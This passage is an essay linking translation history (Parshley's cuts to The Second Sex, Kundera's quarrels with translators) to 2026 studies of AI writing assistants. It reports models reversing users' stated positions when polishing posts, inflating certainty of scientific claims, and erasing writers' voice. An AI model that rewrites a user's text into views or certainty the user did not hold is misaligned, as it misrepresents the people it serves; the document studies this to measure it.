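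For writing assistants, the cause of a change in translation matters more than whether the change is called "universal". Changes that German grammar forces on a translator should not occur when an assistant edits an English draft in English. But a preference for safe, normal wording can also affect that edit, as can the belief that good prose spells out the connections between ideas.

### The editor's share

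Nearly all this research used published books, which editors had also worked on. Kruger's *The effects of editorial intervention* shows how ordinary editing could produce the features that researchers attribute to translation. An editor who clarifies what "this" refers to, completes a fragment and breaks up a long sentence makes the text more explicit, more conventional and less complex. But when Kruger compared translated, edited and unedited English from South Africa in 2012, she found little sign that translation and editing produce the same features. Editing can therefore account for some of the pattern, but it would be rash to attribute all of it to editing.

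To separate a translator's changes from an editor's, researchers need the manuscript the translator handed in, which publishers seldom keep or share. Mario Bisiada obtained such manuscripts for English business articles translated into German. *The editor's invisibility* (2018) compares the originals, the translators' drafts and the printed versions for nominalisation, which means expressing an action as a noun ("the improvement of quality" instead of "to improve quality"). The editors turned many of the nouns back into verbs, so a researcher who had only the magazine would have underestimated how far the translators had moved towards a noun-heavy style. In an earlier study of the same kind of articles, Bisiada found that editors split long sentences, following their house guidelines.

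An editor can correct one kind of drift while adding another, especially if they don't compare the translation with the original. An editor who reads only a German translation judges whether it is good German, much as raters in preference training judge a rewrite without asking the writer what they meant.

### What happened to *The Second Sex*

In 1949 Simone de Beauvoir published *Le deuxième sexe*, a 972-page philosophical study of women's lives. The New York publisher Alfred A. Knopf bought the English rights and hired Howard Parshley, a zoologist at Smith College who had never translated French professionally. His 1953 translation became a bestseller and helped shape a generation of American feminists. It left out parts of the original, but nobody showed in print how much was missing until thirty years later.

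*Rehabilitating Howard M. Parshley* (Bogic, 2009) describes how the philosopher Margaret Simons measured what Parshley had cut from his English translation of Simone de Beauvoir's *The Second Sex*. Simons counted the words on several pages he had translated in full, worked out how many English pages a French page should fill, and predicted the length of every chapter. Where a chapter was much shorter than predicted, she compared the two texts to find the gaps. In 1983 she reported that between 10% and 15% of the book was missing, including half of one history chapter and the names of 78 women. The second volume had lost about 60 pages, 35 of them from the chapter on married women. Parshley had removed most of the extracts from Sophie Tolstoy's diaries, Beauvoir's main evidence of what marriage can do to a wife, but had kept a passage from an Edith Wharton novel about a young man's doubts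 before his wedding.

Parshley also changed the meaning of passages he kept, as the literary scholar Toril Moi described in 2002. Beauvoir wrote that it is *actuellement* almost impossible for a woman to take on motherhood in complete freedom. The word means "at present", but Parshley translated it as "actually", which turned a complaint about conditions in 1949 into a claim about motherhood in general. Moi found that the American philosopher Drucilla Cornell had criticised Beauvoir for advocating that women avoid motherhood in the name of freedom.

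Bauer's *The Second Sex* (2011), a review by another philosopher, gives more examples. Beauvoir wrote that women define themselves as men see them, not as beings who exist *pour soi*, "for themselves". In her philosophy, that means as people whose own choices shape their lives. Parshley's translation has "her true nature in itself", which means the opposite. Elsewhere, Beauvoir wrote that women's condition had so far made it impossible for a woman to be a genius, which Parshley changed to "practically impossible". According to Bauer, he habitually softened her claims like this, and here the starkness was part of her argument.

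### Who did the cutting

Critics blamed Parshley, and so did Beauvoir. Bogic read more than a hundred letters between him and the publisher and found a more complicated story. When Alfred Knopf told Parshley that the firm had bought the rights, he brought up cutting in his second sentence. The first instructions to Parshley included "cut, slash", and Parshley replied that he couldn't do it without losing valuable material.

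Knopf's chief editor, Harold Strauss, wanted Parshley to cut two chapters on the French writers Paul Claudel and André Breton to a page or two each, because Americans didn't know them. Parshley answered that he had hardly known them either until he read Beauvoir. He won that argument after months of letters but lost most of the others, including a long one about "esoteric" words, in which Strauss held up the small vocabulary of Willa Cather's novels as a model. "The truth is that people do not really like good books," Strauss told him. The publisher's wife, Blanche Knopf, who handled the firm's French list, considered existentialism "a dead duck", but Parshley defended it.

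Beauvoir's consent is the least clear part of the story. In 1950 she accepted most of the cuts on a list Parshley had drawn up, but asked him to respect her refusals, and particularly to keep the detail in the historical section. By May 1951 he was well into the second volume and told Blanche Knopf that he was condensing passages beyond those Beauvoir had approved, too many to list. Blanche Knopf replied that the contract forbade this and suggested a tactful letter. Beauvoir then gave him a free hand on condition that the book carry a statement that it was slightly adapted for the American public, since she could not accept its being presented as an exact translation. Parshley and Blanche Knopf both found such a statement ridiculous. In his preface, Parshley admitted to some cutting and condensing at the publisher's request, but said that Beauvoir had approved practically all of it, passage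 by passage. She had asked for much the same disclosure that Nord's principle of loyalty would later require.

The letters show why the book was shortened and its vocabulary made plainer. They don't justify "actually" or "practically", which no editor had asked for. They also don't fully answer Simons's complaint about which passages were cut, because the publisher had left Parshley to propose the cuts. Simons herself doubted there was any plot against Beauvoir. Parshley admired the book and kept working on the translation after a heart attack. He also assured Beauvoir that her ideas were intact, and he seems to have believed it.

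### The second attempt

In 2009 the British publisher Jonathan Cape brought out a new translation by Constance Borde and Sheila Malovany-Chevallier, two American teachers of English in Paris. They restored everything Parshley had cut and kept as close as they could to Beauvoir's wording, semicolons and paragraphs, some nearly three pages long.

Moi had campaigned for a new translation and was appalled by this one. In a 2010 review, she attacked its vocabulary, syntax and tenses. Joris's *Translation Problems* quotes some of the phrases she objected to, including "man's work equal", "leisure in château life" and "the adulteress wife". The translators defended themselves in a letter to the London Review of Books. Moi had wanted "mother right", the usual English translation of a term used by the Swiss scholar Johann Bachofen, but Beauvoir had used ordinary French words for it. The translators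 replied that they were translating Beauvoir. Times Higher Education's review, *The Second Sex* (2010), was more favorable and welcomed the return of the missing material.

Bauer thinks the new translation is better than Parshley's on some crucial points but harder to read overall, and compares the two on a passage about ancient Persia. The new translation follows Beauvoir through one long sentence, from polygamy and obedience to sibling incest, and then says that "she" is in charge of educating the children. Parshley used three sentences and wrote "The wife was responsible", which made the text more explicit and quicker for an English reader to understand. Moi, following the linguist Jacqueline Guillemin-Flescher, says more generally that English needs clearer links between clauses than French does. A translator who doesn't add them can make a writer who was clear in French look muddled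 in English.

The two versions fit Toury's laws fairly well. Parshley's publisher thought little of French existentialism and wanted a book for the general reader, and Parshley's translation was heavily standardized. By 2009 Beauvoir was a classic, and her new translators left many traces of the French in their English. One book can't confirm a law, and inexperience may explain as much as prestige, since neither Parshley nor his successors had translated a long theoretical work before.

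### Kundera's quarrel with his translators

Beauvoir left her translators alone because she had other books to write, but Kundera could not. In *The Art of the Novel* (1986), he recalls that the English publisher of *The Joke* cut its reflective passages and its chapters on music, and changed the order of the parts. Four characters take turns telling the story, and their accounts overlap and go back in time. The 1969 London edition rearranged them to make the chronology easier to follow. It kept every event, but Kundera had ordered the book so that readers hear one character's version before discovering how another saw it. He protested in the *Times Literary Supplement* and compared the publisher's attitude to that of Soviet cultural officials.

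Several other English versions followed. Kundera at first welcomed Michael Henry Heim's complete translation of 1982, then decided that it wasn't his book either. In 1992 he published a version he had revised himself, but this did not settle what the original was. The political scientist Allison Stanger compared the new text with the Czech and found that Kundera had left out passages of his own. An author may change his mind, but a translator in 1969 could not have been faithful to decisions Kundera had not yet made.

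Kundera makes his most precise complaint about translators in *Testaments Betrayed* (1993), where he spends a chapter on one sentence from Franz Kafka's *The Castle*. In it, the hero, K., and a barmaid lie together on the floor of a taproom. Kafka uses "hours" three times and "shared" twice, for their breath and their heartbeats. One French translator kept "hours" but wrote "mingled" breath and "common" heartbeats. Translators also looked for richer verbs where Kafka used plain ones such as "to be". Kundera called this a reflex for synonyms and found it in nearly all translators.

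Schools teach people not to repeat words, so translators seem to have a poor vocabulary when they repeat one and seem accomplished when they use synonyms. In Pym's terms, the synonym is the low-risk choice. Kundera argues that translators should put the author's personal style first, but that most follow the common notion of good French or good English instead. In his view, writers worth translating depart from that notion on purpose, so correcting them removes part of their style. He may overstate the case, because repetition has different effects in German and French, and some of Kafka's repetitions could be habit. But when a translator replaces them, readers can't judge for themselves whether they were deliberate. AI rewriting raises the same problem when it replaces a writer's favourite words.

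### Fluency and the invisible translator

Readers rarely notice any of this, and Lawrence Venuti, who also criticized Nida's handshake example, argued that they are not meant to. In *The Translator's Invisibility* (1995), he collected British and American reviews and found that critics praised translations for being fluent and natural, if they mentioned the translating at all. A fluent translation reads as though the author had written it in English, so readers believe they are in direct contact with the author and are less likely to ask about the thousands of decisions the translator made.

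Venuti used the term domestication for translation that brings a foreign text into line with the values of the receiving culture. He thought fluency made it especially effective, because readers who meet familiar ideas in familiar prose take them for the author's. He also connected it with translators' low pay and weak legal rights, since publishers have little reason to reward work that nobody sees. He recommended foreignizing translation instead, in which the translator departs from standard English so that readers notice they are reading a translation. When he translated a nineteenth-century Italian novel by Igino Tarchetti, he mixed old-fashioned English with modern colloquialisms.

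This comes close to Schleiermacher's advice to move the reader towards the author, but a translator can become highly visible without getting any nearer to the original. Tarchetti, for example, did not write modern American slang. The second English translation of *The Second Sex* suggests that awkward English may hide an author's meaning as much as smooth English does. Other scholars have pointed out that publishers in many languages prefer fluent translations, so the preference is not unique to Britain or America. In *Beyond the Translator's Invisibility*, Freeth (2024) describes the question of how visible a translator should be as an "evergreen topic".

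Venuti is more convincing about what readers can detect. "Practically impossible" and the sentence that made Beauvoir seem to oppose motherhood are both good English, so a reader without French had no reason to doubt them. Someone who gets a revised draft back from an assistant can check it more easily because they can read both versions. But they would still have to compare the two line by line, which is much of the work they had hoped to avoid.

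## Whether revision keeps the writer's position

In 2026 several teams of researchers gave human writing to AI models and compared the output with the originals. They found changes in the positions argued and in how firmly they were argued, and many of the changes went in the same direction.

### Random error and directional bias

A revision is faithful to the writer's stance if it keeps both the position and how strongly the writer stated it. The rewritten letter about phones changed both. If it had kept the request for a single term but turned it into a demand, it would have changed only the strength.

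Changes in how strongly a claim is stated are harder to spot. *MindCopilot* (2026), an evaluation of co-writing models, gives the example of deleting "some studies suggest". The topic and claim stay the same, so a program that scores similarity of meaning barely detects the change, but the writer now asserts as fact something they had only reported. *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (2026) treats the strength of a claim and the evidence for it as separate questions, and dropping the parent's "maybe" from a letter misreports the parent's view even if phone bans work very well.

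Suppose a researcher scores letters to school boards about phone bans from 0 (firmly against) to 1 (firmly in favour). The drift is *y* − *x*, where *x* is a letter's score before revision and *y* is its score after. If an assistant moves half of 1,000 letters up by 0.1 and the other half down by 0.1, the average drift is zero, although the assistant has misrepresented every writer a little. If it moves all 1,000 up by 0.1, it misrepresents each writer no more than in the first case, but the public now looks keener on phone bans to school boards than it is. Collecting more letters won't remove this directional bias.

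The average change can also be zero when supporters move down and opponents move up, both towards the middle. Researchers therefore need to look at each side separately as well as at the average.

### Eighty-six essays on self-driving cars

Abdulhai and colleagues, who reported the grammar check that dropped a student's "perhaps", took that essay from a set by 86 university students. Each student wrote an opinion piece for or against self-driving cars, suitable for a local newspaper, then revised it after an expert commented on it. The students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT's release, so their second drafts show how they revised without a chatbot. The researchers gave the first drafts and the experts' comments to gpt-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a Claude Haiku model, with five different instructions.

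| Name of the instruction | What it asked for |
|---|---|
| General | Revise the essay |
| Minimal | Rewrite the essay at a similar length |
| Grammar | Revise the essay for grammar |
| Completion | Treat the text as a first paragraph and finish the essay |
| Expansion | Add detail and depth |

They then converted every version into an embedding and measured how far and in which direction each revision had moved the essay. The students' own revisions moved their essays a short way in many directions. The models' revisions moved them further and mostly in one direction, into a region that contained none of the students' essays. Embeddings respond to style and length as well as meaning, so this apparent directional bias doesn't by itself show that anyone's position changed.

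The paper stresses that even light edits alter meaning, but its appendix gives two reasons to treat that claim with caution. First, the "minimal" instruction asked for a rewrite, although the main text describes it as making only necessary corrections. It moved essays about as far as the instruction to expand them did (0.31 against 0.35 for Gemini, and 0.23 against 0.20 for Haiku). Second, when the models saw only the draft, grammar edits moved essays by only 0.010 to 0.013, measured with a different embedding. When the models also saw the expert's comments, those figures rose to 0.033 for Gemini and 0.042 for gpt-5-mini. The comments went well beyond grammar, and most people who ask for a grammar check supply nothing like them.

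Some of the grammar edits did change a conclusion, however. One student argued that self-driving cars were expensive and easy to hack, and would be "more of a hindrance to society than a help". In its grammar edit, gpt-5-mini wrote that they were "likely" to be a hindrance "in the near term". It also recommended improving ordinary cars "for now" while cautious testing of self-driving ones continues. The student had rejected the technology outright and never asked for more testing. When revising the essay, the student kept the original conclusion word for word.

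In another case, the student and the model revised a draft in opposite directions. The draft opened with a car crash that had injured a roommate's friends, weighed the arguments for and against self-driving cars, and ended with the student wary of them and unwilling to buy one. In the second draft, the student opposed them, partly because drivers would lose their jobs. gpt-5-mini's general revision supported "continued development and careful integration", though it kept the refusal to buy one for now. It also attributed the crash partly to impaired judgement, which the student had not said of these friends. The model's expanded version included a memory of how ordinary the trip had felt, although the student had not been in the car.

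Abdulhai and colleagues conclude that the models pulled the essays towards supporting self-driving cars. They base this on reading examples, not on counting essays that changed sides, and one example in their appendix fits it badly. An enthusiastic student wrote that traffic accidents could eventually cease, but gpt-5-mini's grammar edit weakened this to a claim that self-driving cars could substantially reduce crashes, and added worries about hacking and lost jobs. These three essays suggest a pull towards cautious, regulated adoption, which would make opponents of the technology sound more favourable and enthusiasts less so.

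### Does money lead to happiness?

Abdulhai and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 100 Americans wrote an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly chose 55 who could use a chatbot based on gpt-4o-mini however they liked, while the other 45 had to write without one. The researchers then split the 55 into 27 who had relied heavily on the chatbot and 28 who had taken little or none of their text from it, including 12 who had refused to use it for the essay.

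Another model, GPT-4o, classified each essay as for, against or neutral. The proportion of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among heavy users than among people without the chatbot. This is a relative increase, so if 30 in every 100 essays written without the chatbot had been neutral, about 51 in every 100 by heavy users would have been. The paper gives the p-value as 0.017 in one place and below 0.036 in another. Either would meet the usual threshold for significance, but the groups were small.

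The study randomly assigned access to the chatbot, but participants chose how much to use it. People without a firm opinion may well have used it more, and they might have written neutral essays anyway. The comparison of heavy users with the control group was therefore not randomized, as a comparison of all 55 people with access to the 45 without it would have been.

In the published transcripts, one heavy user asked for an introduction arguing that people need some money for basic needs but that money alone can't bring true happiness. The chatbot had just offered a list of ideas, many of them balanced, but the user chose this thesis. Another user asked for an "objective" opening, then a more subjective paragraph, then a conclusion, but never told the chatbot what they thought, so it had no stated opinion to misrepresent. To find out whether the chatbot had changed people's positions, the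 researchers would have needed to ask for them beforehand, but the questionnaire before the task covered only AI and writing habits.

The heavy users rated their essays as less creative and much less in their own voice than the control group did, but the two groups were about equally satisfied with their essays. They also relied more on statistics and expert opinion, while people writing alone drew more on their own experience. An earlier version of the study with 50 users, *How LLMs Distort & Transform Our Language*, also reported a loss of voice and creativity.

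### Conference reviews

The paper's third study covers professionals. The International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine-learning conference, forbids reviewers to generate their reviews with AI, but a detection program classed 21% of the roughly 75,000 reviews for its 2026 meeting as AI-generated. Abdulhai and colleagues selected about 9,000 papers that had one review by a person and one by AI, so that both groups of reviews covered the same papers.

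According to the abstract, the AI-generated reviews gave scores a full point higher on average. The body of the paper gives averages of 4.43 for AI and 4.13 for people, a difference of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 10. It describes the AI average as 10% higher, but it is about 7% higher.

The reasons for the scores differed more. A model listed up to three strengths and three weaknesses from each review. Lack of clarity filled 4.6% of the available weakness slots for human reviews, but only 1.9% for AI-generated ones. Reproducibility filled 0.6% of the available strength slots for human reviews and 1.5% for AI-generated ones.

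This matters to authors whose papers are under review, but it is weak evidence about faithfulness. Nobody recorded what the reviewers thought of the papers before they used AI, and some may have had no opinion until the model produced one. Reviewers who break the rules may also be more generous or more hurried than other reviewers.

### How firmly the writer seems to believe it

In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked people for their positions before AI wrote for them. In the main study, 1,501 British adults rated their agreement with political proposals from 0 to 100, listed their reasons, and wrote a paragraph on each proposal. Claude, ChatGPT or DeepSeek then wrote another paragraph from the rating, the reasons or the writer's own paragraph. The writers could edit the result until it reflected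 their opinion. About 10,000 other people read the paragraphs without knowing which ones involved AI.

When AI had helped, readers rated the same writers' opinions 4.5 points more extreme on a 100-point scale and the writers 7.8 points more confident in them. Writers whose own words put them near the bottom for confidence gained about 18 points, while those near the top gained fewer than three, so the writers differed less in how confident they sounded. Distortion was greatest when the model had only the rating, averaging 10.5 points across 20 scales that also covered traits such as clarity and friendliness. It fell to 6.0 points when the model was asked to improve the writer's full paragraph, and to 4.8 when it was asked to rewrite it.

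The writers edited only 23% of the AI paragraphs and preferred the AI version to their own in 63% of cases, usually because they thought it reflected their opinion better. Some may have been right, since a quickly typed paragraph can sound less certain than its writer is. But most writers said they didn't want AI to make them seem more extreme.

These results appear to contradict the neutral essays about money. This may be because Röttger and colleagues' writers gave the model a position and got back a firm argument for it, while many of the heavy users gave the chatbot little more than a question and got back a survey of both sides. Neither experiment tested this explanation.

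Models also make statements sound more certain when the text doesn't argue for an opinion. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, had five models paraphrase sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports, or rewrite them for newspaper readers and patients. A sixth model judged whether the original or the new version sounded more certain, without being told which was which. Its judgements matched the average human judgement better than a typical individual's did, although people often disagreed with one another.

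Simple paraphrasing changed the certainty of 37.5% to 64% of the scientific findings, depending on the model. Rewriting them as news changed up to 75%. Most of the models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise the certainty as to lower it. In one case, a radiologist suggested lung disease as one possible explanation for a feature on a scan, and the paraphrase gave it as the cause. Repeated paraphrasing can also add to the errors. Claude Haiku 4.5 raised the certainty of 20% of the medical sentences after one paraphrase, and of 40% after five.

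Human writers also exaggerate claims. Belem and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that around 30% of scientific findings are exaggerated by the time they reach the media.

### Posts on contested topics

The strongest evidence that editing favours one side comes from short social media posts. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models from the GPT, Llama, Gemma, Ministral and Qwen families on 13 contested topics. In one task the models improved Twitter posts, and in the other they turned a one-sentence argument into a post. The models were instructed to keep "the user's voice and meaning". The request varied and could be to improve a post, polish it or make it more engaging.

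The researchers scored opinions with five embedding models, each comparing a text with the average supporting text and the average opposing text on the topic. The combined score ran from 0 for "against" to 1 for "in favour". It placed human-written texts on the correct side 82% to 93% of the time, depending on the topic. Each post's drift was its score after editing minus its score before. The researchers then used a statistical model to estimate the average drift for each topic, accounting for the side the original had taken and for repeated edits of the same post.

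When Gemma 3 12B improved Twitter posts, it shifted them in favour of feminism, abortion, the reality of climate change, Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, and against atheism. The other models had broadly similar results, though the bias was not statistically significant for a few combinations of model and topic. Across both tasks, the models tended to favour gun control and marijuana legalisation and to oppose the death penalty, according to the University of Oxford's *AI tools that can steer public opinion fall outside current regulation*.

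Tsirtsis and colleagues also asked the models to write their own statements on each topic. The more favourable a model's statement was, the more its edits tended to push posts in favour. The correlation was moderate, at .41, so the stated opinions account for about a sixth of the variation in editing bias. Atheism was an exception, because the models made favourable statements about it but their edits pushed posts against it. A chatbot's stated opinion is therefore a poor predictor of how it will edit other people's opinions.

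To check their scoring, the researchers told Gemma to hold conservative or liberal views. The biases shifted in the expected directions, most clearly for Clinton and Trump. This makes it less likely that the scoring method had produced the biases. It also means that whoever writes an editing tool's hidden instructions can change its bias. Tsirtsis and colleagues then model how such small shifts might spread through a social network.

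### Rewrites that changed sides

In their main analysis, Tsirtsis and colleagues left out every rewrite whose score fell on the opposite side from the original, because they reasoned that people would be unlikely to publish a post that contradicted their views. Their main figures therefore show only how far posts moved without changing sides, and exclude the worst failures. The appendix reports how often these reversals happened and shows that including them leaves the overall pattern much the same.

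Reversals of the writer's position were common on some topics and mostly went in one direction. When Gemma 3 12B revised posts about feminism, 61% of the posts opposing it ended up supporting it, while only 0.4% of the supporting posts ended up opposing it. A program scored the posts, and no human readers checked its scores. It may have misclassified polite criticism of feminism as support, so the true figure could be lower than 61%.

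In some of the published examples, though, the revision clearly reversed the writer's position. One Twitter user mocked the United Nations with "ice cracking in the summer?? SO ALARMING" and a hashtag calling climate change a hoax. Ministral's version reported new research on thinning Arctic ice and ended with a hashtag calling for climate action. The model had taken the sarcasm literally and replaced the hashtag that made it obvious. In another example, a revision added a pro-choice hashtag to a post calling abortion murder.

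Most people would probably notice if a revision switched their hashtag to the opposing side. It is less certain that they would catch a reversal in a longer text, because the writers in Röttger and colleagues' study edited few of the AI paragraphs.

### Whether larger or newer models do better

The rates of reversal let readers compare models of different sizes. The first two columns of figures are for improving existing posts, and the last two for drafting posts from arguments.

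| Model | Feminism: against to in favour | Climate change: denial to acceptance | Gun control: against to in favour | Death penalty: in favour to against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 60.8% | 56.7% | 31.6% | 21.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 51.0% | 53.7% | 15.4% | 20.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.7% | 47.3% | 28.1% | 21.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 41.7% | 36.7% | 22.5% | 13.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 30.0% | 21.5% | 18.0% | 17.0% |
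| Qwen3 32B | 35.7% | 28.6% | 14.7% | 15.4% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 59.4% | 50.1% | 32.0% | 23.1% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 17.0% | 19.5% | 37.1% | 12.9% |
| gpt-5.6-luna | 18.8% | 14.9% | 20.8% | 11.2% |

The larger Gemma and Llama models did better than the smaller ones in all four columns, though often only slightly. The larger Qwen model did worse on feminism and climate change. OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, the only proprietary model in the test, had the lowest rates for climate change and the death penalty, but about a fifth of its posts based on arguments against gun control supported gun control. gpt-oss-20b had a slightly lower rate on feminism, but it refused to improve 9% of the Twitter posts. The rates exclude refusals, so its rate may leave out some of the most hostile posts.

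A model's size did not predict how often it changed a text's certainty either. Of the five models that Belem and colleagues tested, Llama 3.3 70B changed certainty most often, in 49% of cases on average. The much smaller Qwen3 8B did so in 38%, and gpt-5.4-nano did so least often, in 30%. In Röttger and colleagues' study, Claude, ChatGPT and DeepSeek distorted readers' impressions by almost exactly the same amount.

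Some newer models clearly do better, but the studies don't compare successive versions of one model on the same texts, which would show how quickly the problem is shrinking. They also don't test the strongest models available in late 2026.

### Why positions might drift

The request may be part of the cause. Asking for a "more engaging" text invites a stronger opinion, and a newspaper story usually presents a finding as news. Belem and colleagues noticed that Claude and Gemini adopted phrases from science journalism, such as "Scientists have discovered", while gpt-5.4-nano tended to keep the researchers' "We find". But this can't explain why asking a model to polish a post would favour one side of the gun debate.

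Another possibility is that opinions a model absorbed from its training data influence its edits. The correlation of .41 and the similarity between models from different companies, which train on much of the same internet text, are consistent with this. They are also consistent with the data shaping the models' stated opinions and editing habits separately.

A third possible explanation is a bias towards positive language. *CLEAR* (2025), a study of how models rewrite arguments, cites evidence that models write in a more positive tone than people do, and warns that this could turn an argument against something into an argument for it. Such a bias would explain why Gemma's edits favoured both Clinton and Trump, which a simple political leaning would not. It may also explain the puzzle about atheism, because many of the atheist posts attack religion, and making them more positive makes them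 less atheist. For example, one user wrote that Jesus "wasn't real", and Gemma's version said that his story continues to inspire people. This explanation is a guess from a few examples, and researchers could test it by comparing edits of hostile and friendly posts on the same side of a question.

Abdulhai and colleagues suggest preference training as a possible cause, since rewarding text that raters like might teach models to write whatever most people find convincing. They note that the models' edits of the student essays contained more emotional and more analytical language, and they compare the result to clickbait. On their project page, they say that optimizing for preferences is not enough to preserve meaning.

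This remains a hypothesis, though Röttger and colleagues provide some indirect support. The writers in their study were generally most tolerant of the largest distortions, such as seeming better informed. When the researchers used people's ratings to steer models away from making writers seem extreme, users accepted the results less often. So people tend to like text that distorts, and training on their choices could reinforce the distortion. But all of these experiments tested models that had already been through every stage of training. To isolate the effect of preference training, someone would have to give the same drafts to one model before and after that stage and compare the edits. If the earlier version already pushed posts towards gun control, the cause would lie in the text the model first learned from.

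## Whether revision keeps the writer's voice

A revision can preserve a writer's position and still make the text sound as if someone else wrote it. Researchers have measured this by counting features of the text and by asking the writers, and the two methods give conflicting results.

### What voice is

A writer's voice, the register and the genre all affect how a text sounds. Suppose a woman opens half her sentences with "Right, so" and joins everything with "and". She writes more formally to her bank than to her sister, and linguists call this variation between situations register. If she is complaining to the bank, her letter will have an account number at the top and a demand at the end, which are conventions of the genre. Her voice consists of the habits that would let her sister recognise both letters as hers. Voice is separate from quality, since a tedious writer can have an unmistakable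 voice and an editor can improve a text by removing the writer's voice.

Voice is hard to tell from register in a single letter, because "can't" may be a personal habit or just what anyone would write to a sister. Researchers therefore compare many texts. Stylometry, the statistical study of style, measures features such as comma use, sentence length and the frequency of function words (grammatical words like "of", "the" and "but"). Function words help to identify who wrote an anonymous text because people use them whatever the topic and seldom think about them.

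### Three hundred personal stories

Van Nuenen (2026), in *Voice Under Revision*, gave 300 true first-person stories to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The stories averaged 244 words and came from sources such as Reddit posts, transcribed oral histories and written recollections. Each model revised every original under three separate prompts. One asked it to improve the story while preserving its meaning, another to improve it while preserving "the author's voice and emotional tone", and the third just to rewrite it. Van Nuenen compared the 2,700 resulting versions with the originals on 13 stylistic markers.

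When asked to improve the story, all three models moved all 13 markers in the same direction. The average effect size (Cohen's *d*, the average change divided by a standard deviation) was 1.11, and researchers conventionally call anything above 0.8 large. GPT-5.4 changed the stories least (0.60) and Gemini most (1.45). The average effect was about the same (1.16) when the request was to rewrite the story, without the word "improve".

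Some of the 13 markers overlap. Three measure how little a text repeats its words, and a fourth, the share of the text made up of its 50 most common words, tends to fall when repetition does. The agreement between three companies' models is still striking, and it also covers punctuation and pronouns.

The stories lost nearly a third of their contractions and some of their "I"s and "we"s. In one, a teenager writes about a break-up in long, breathless sentences and ends, "I can't stop crying." GPT-5.4 split the sentences up, corrected the spelling and wrote "I cannot stop crying." The models also raised the number of commas in a typical story from about 8 to 13, and the proportion of stories with at least one dash from 26% to 72%. They chose longer and more varied words, and used words for emotions more often.

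Another five markers measured how the narrators told their stories. "Because", "therefore" and similar words became less common (*d* = −0.47), while abstract nouns such as "realization" (+0.58) and phrases of hindsight such as "looking back" (+0.49) became more common. Narrators who had been working out why something happened now tended to sound as though they had understood it long ago.

The results for contractions are the least consistent. Van Nuenen suggests that the models move every text towards one middle register, because GPT-5.4 removed contractions from the oral histories but slightly increased them in the more formal recollections. But GPT-5.4 also increased them in the Reddit posts, which had the most contractions to begin with.

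### Asking for the author's voice

Instructing the models to preserve the author's voice reduced the average effect by 32%, to 0.76, which is still nearly large. The direction of the effects mostly stayed the same. The exceptions were contractions and sentence length, where GPT-5.4 and Claude overcorrected, using shorter sentences and slightly more contractions than the authors had.

The instruction reduced what the models added more than what they removed. It cut the increases in emotion words and word length by about 55%, but the losses of first-person pronouns and function words by only 10% to 15%. Stated causes hardly recovered either (−0.39 instead of −0.47). Van Nuenen offers this asymmetry as one possible interpretation and does not test its cause. One reason may be that a model can leave out an embellishment, but has to reproduce every "I" and "because" to keep them.

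Some of the results don't fit this pattern. The models restored almost all the verbs of action and perception they had removed, but kept most of the phrases of hindsight they had added. Another explanation is that the models restored the features people commonly associate with a personal voice, such as contractions, short sentences and vivid action, and missed those that only statistical analysis would reveal. The request also mentioned emotional tone, which may be why the use of emotion words improved so much.

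Telling Claude to preserve the writer's voice occasionally backfired. One narrator had noticed a stranger using the name "disgusting trash" on a chat server and messaged them to ask if they were okay. Claude added "Something inside me shifted" and "Maybe especially strangers," which imitate a voice other than the narrator's. Van Nuenen chose this example because the rewrite changed so much, so most rewrites were probably milder.

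### Whether software can still tell who wrote it

If revision removes a writer's habits, a program that identifies writers by those habits should no longer be able to identify the writer. Malik and Awan (2026), in *The Assistant Erased You*, tested this on blog posts by 50 people. LUAR, a program that represents an author's style as an embedding, matched 81.5% of the original posts to the right blogger. After a small Qwen model had rewritten the posts to be clear and professional, LUAR matched only 15%. Rewriting with GPT-4o-mini or Gemini Flash reduced accuracy almost as much. A conventional grammar checker reduced it by only 15 percentage points, so most of the loss came from rewriting rather than correcting mistakes. Asking the model to preserve the author's voice did not prevent most of the loss.

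With news articles, however, LUAR identified the journalists about as well after rewriting as before. Each journalist covered a fixed subject, so the program could rely on the topic. When topic can identify the author, a high score doesn't prove that the writer's voice has survived.

Studies differ on how editing changes a text. Shan, Lee and Hao (2026), in *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, had three open-weight models edit about 1,000 documents in many different ways. Editing sharply lowered the share of content words (*d* = −3.10), whereas van Nuenen's stories lost function words. It made vocabulary only slightly more varied (+0.24), and one of the models, GPT-OSS 120B, behaved quite differently from the other two. The conflict may partly result from how words were counted, because Shan and colleagues include punctuation marks in the total, so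 extra commas alone would lower the share of content words. But the two studies also used different texts, models and instructions, so we can't safely assume that van Nuenen's findings on personal stories apply to every assistant and every kind of text.

Any revision changes some words, so a fair test compares an assistant's revisions with a person's. In the essays on self-driving cars, Abdulhai and colleagues measured how much the mix of words changed between drafts, with 0 meaning no change. The students' own revisions mostly scored between 0.2 and 0.3. Claude Haiku's general revisions averaged 0.48, and many of gpt-5-mini's exceeded 0.7. But the students were revising their own work, and a hired editor might well have changed more.

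### Editing the voice back in

Writers can also start from an AI draft and try to make it sound like themselves. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026) recruited people to do this with texts in which personal style matters, such as wedding vows, apologies and eulogies, and analysed the work of 81 of them. Each participant listed the details they wanted to include in six such texts. They wrote two of the texts alone. For the other four, OpenAI's o4-mini wrote a draft, and the participant spent at least two minutes editing each one to sound like themselves.

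The researchers used LUAR to compare the drafts with each participant's unaided writing and with AI text. They also asked participants how well each text captured their style. The effect sizes below are Hedges' *g*, a version of Cohen's *d* that corrects for small samples.

| Comparison | *g* | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the writer's unaided texts, after editing against before | +0.55 | 0.38 to 0.71 |
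| Similarity to AI text, after editing against before | −0.41 | −0.44 to −0.39 |
| Edited text: similarity to the writer's unaided texts against similarity to AI text | −1.43 | −1.55 to −1.32 |
| How well the text captures the writer's style, by their own rating: edited text against AI draft | +0.56 | 0.42 to 0.69 |
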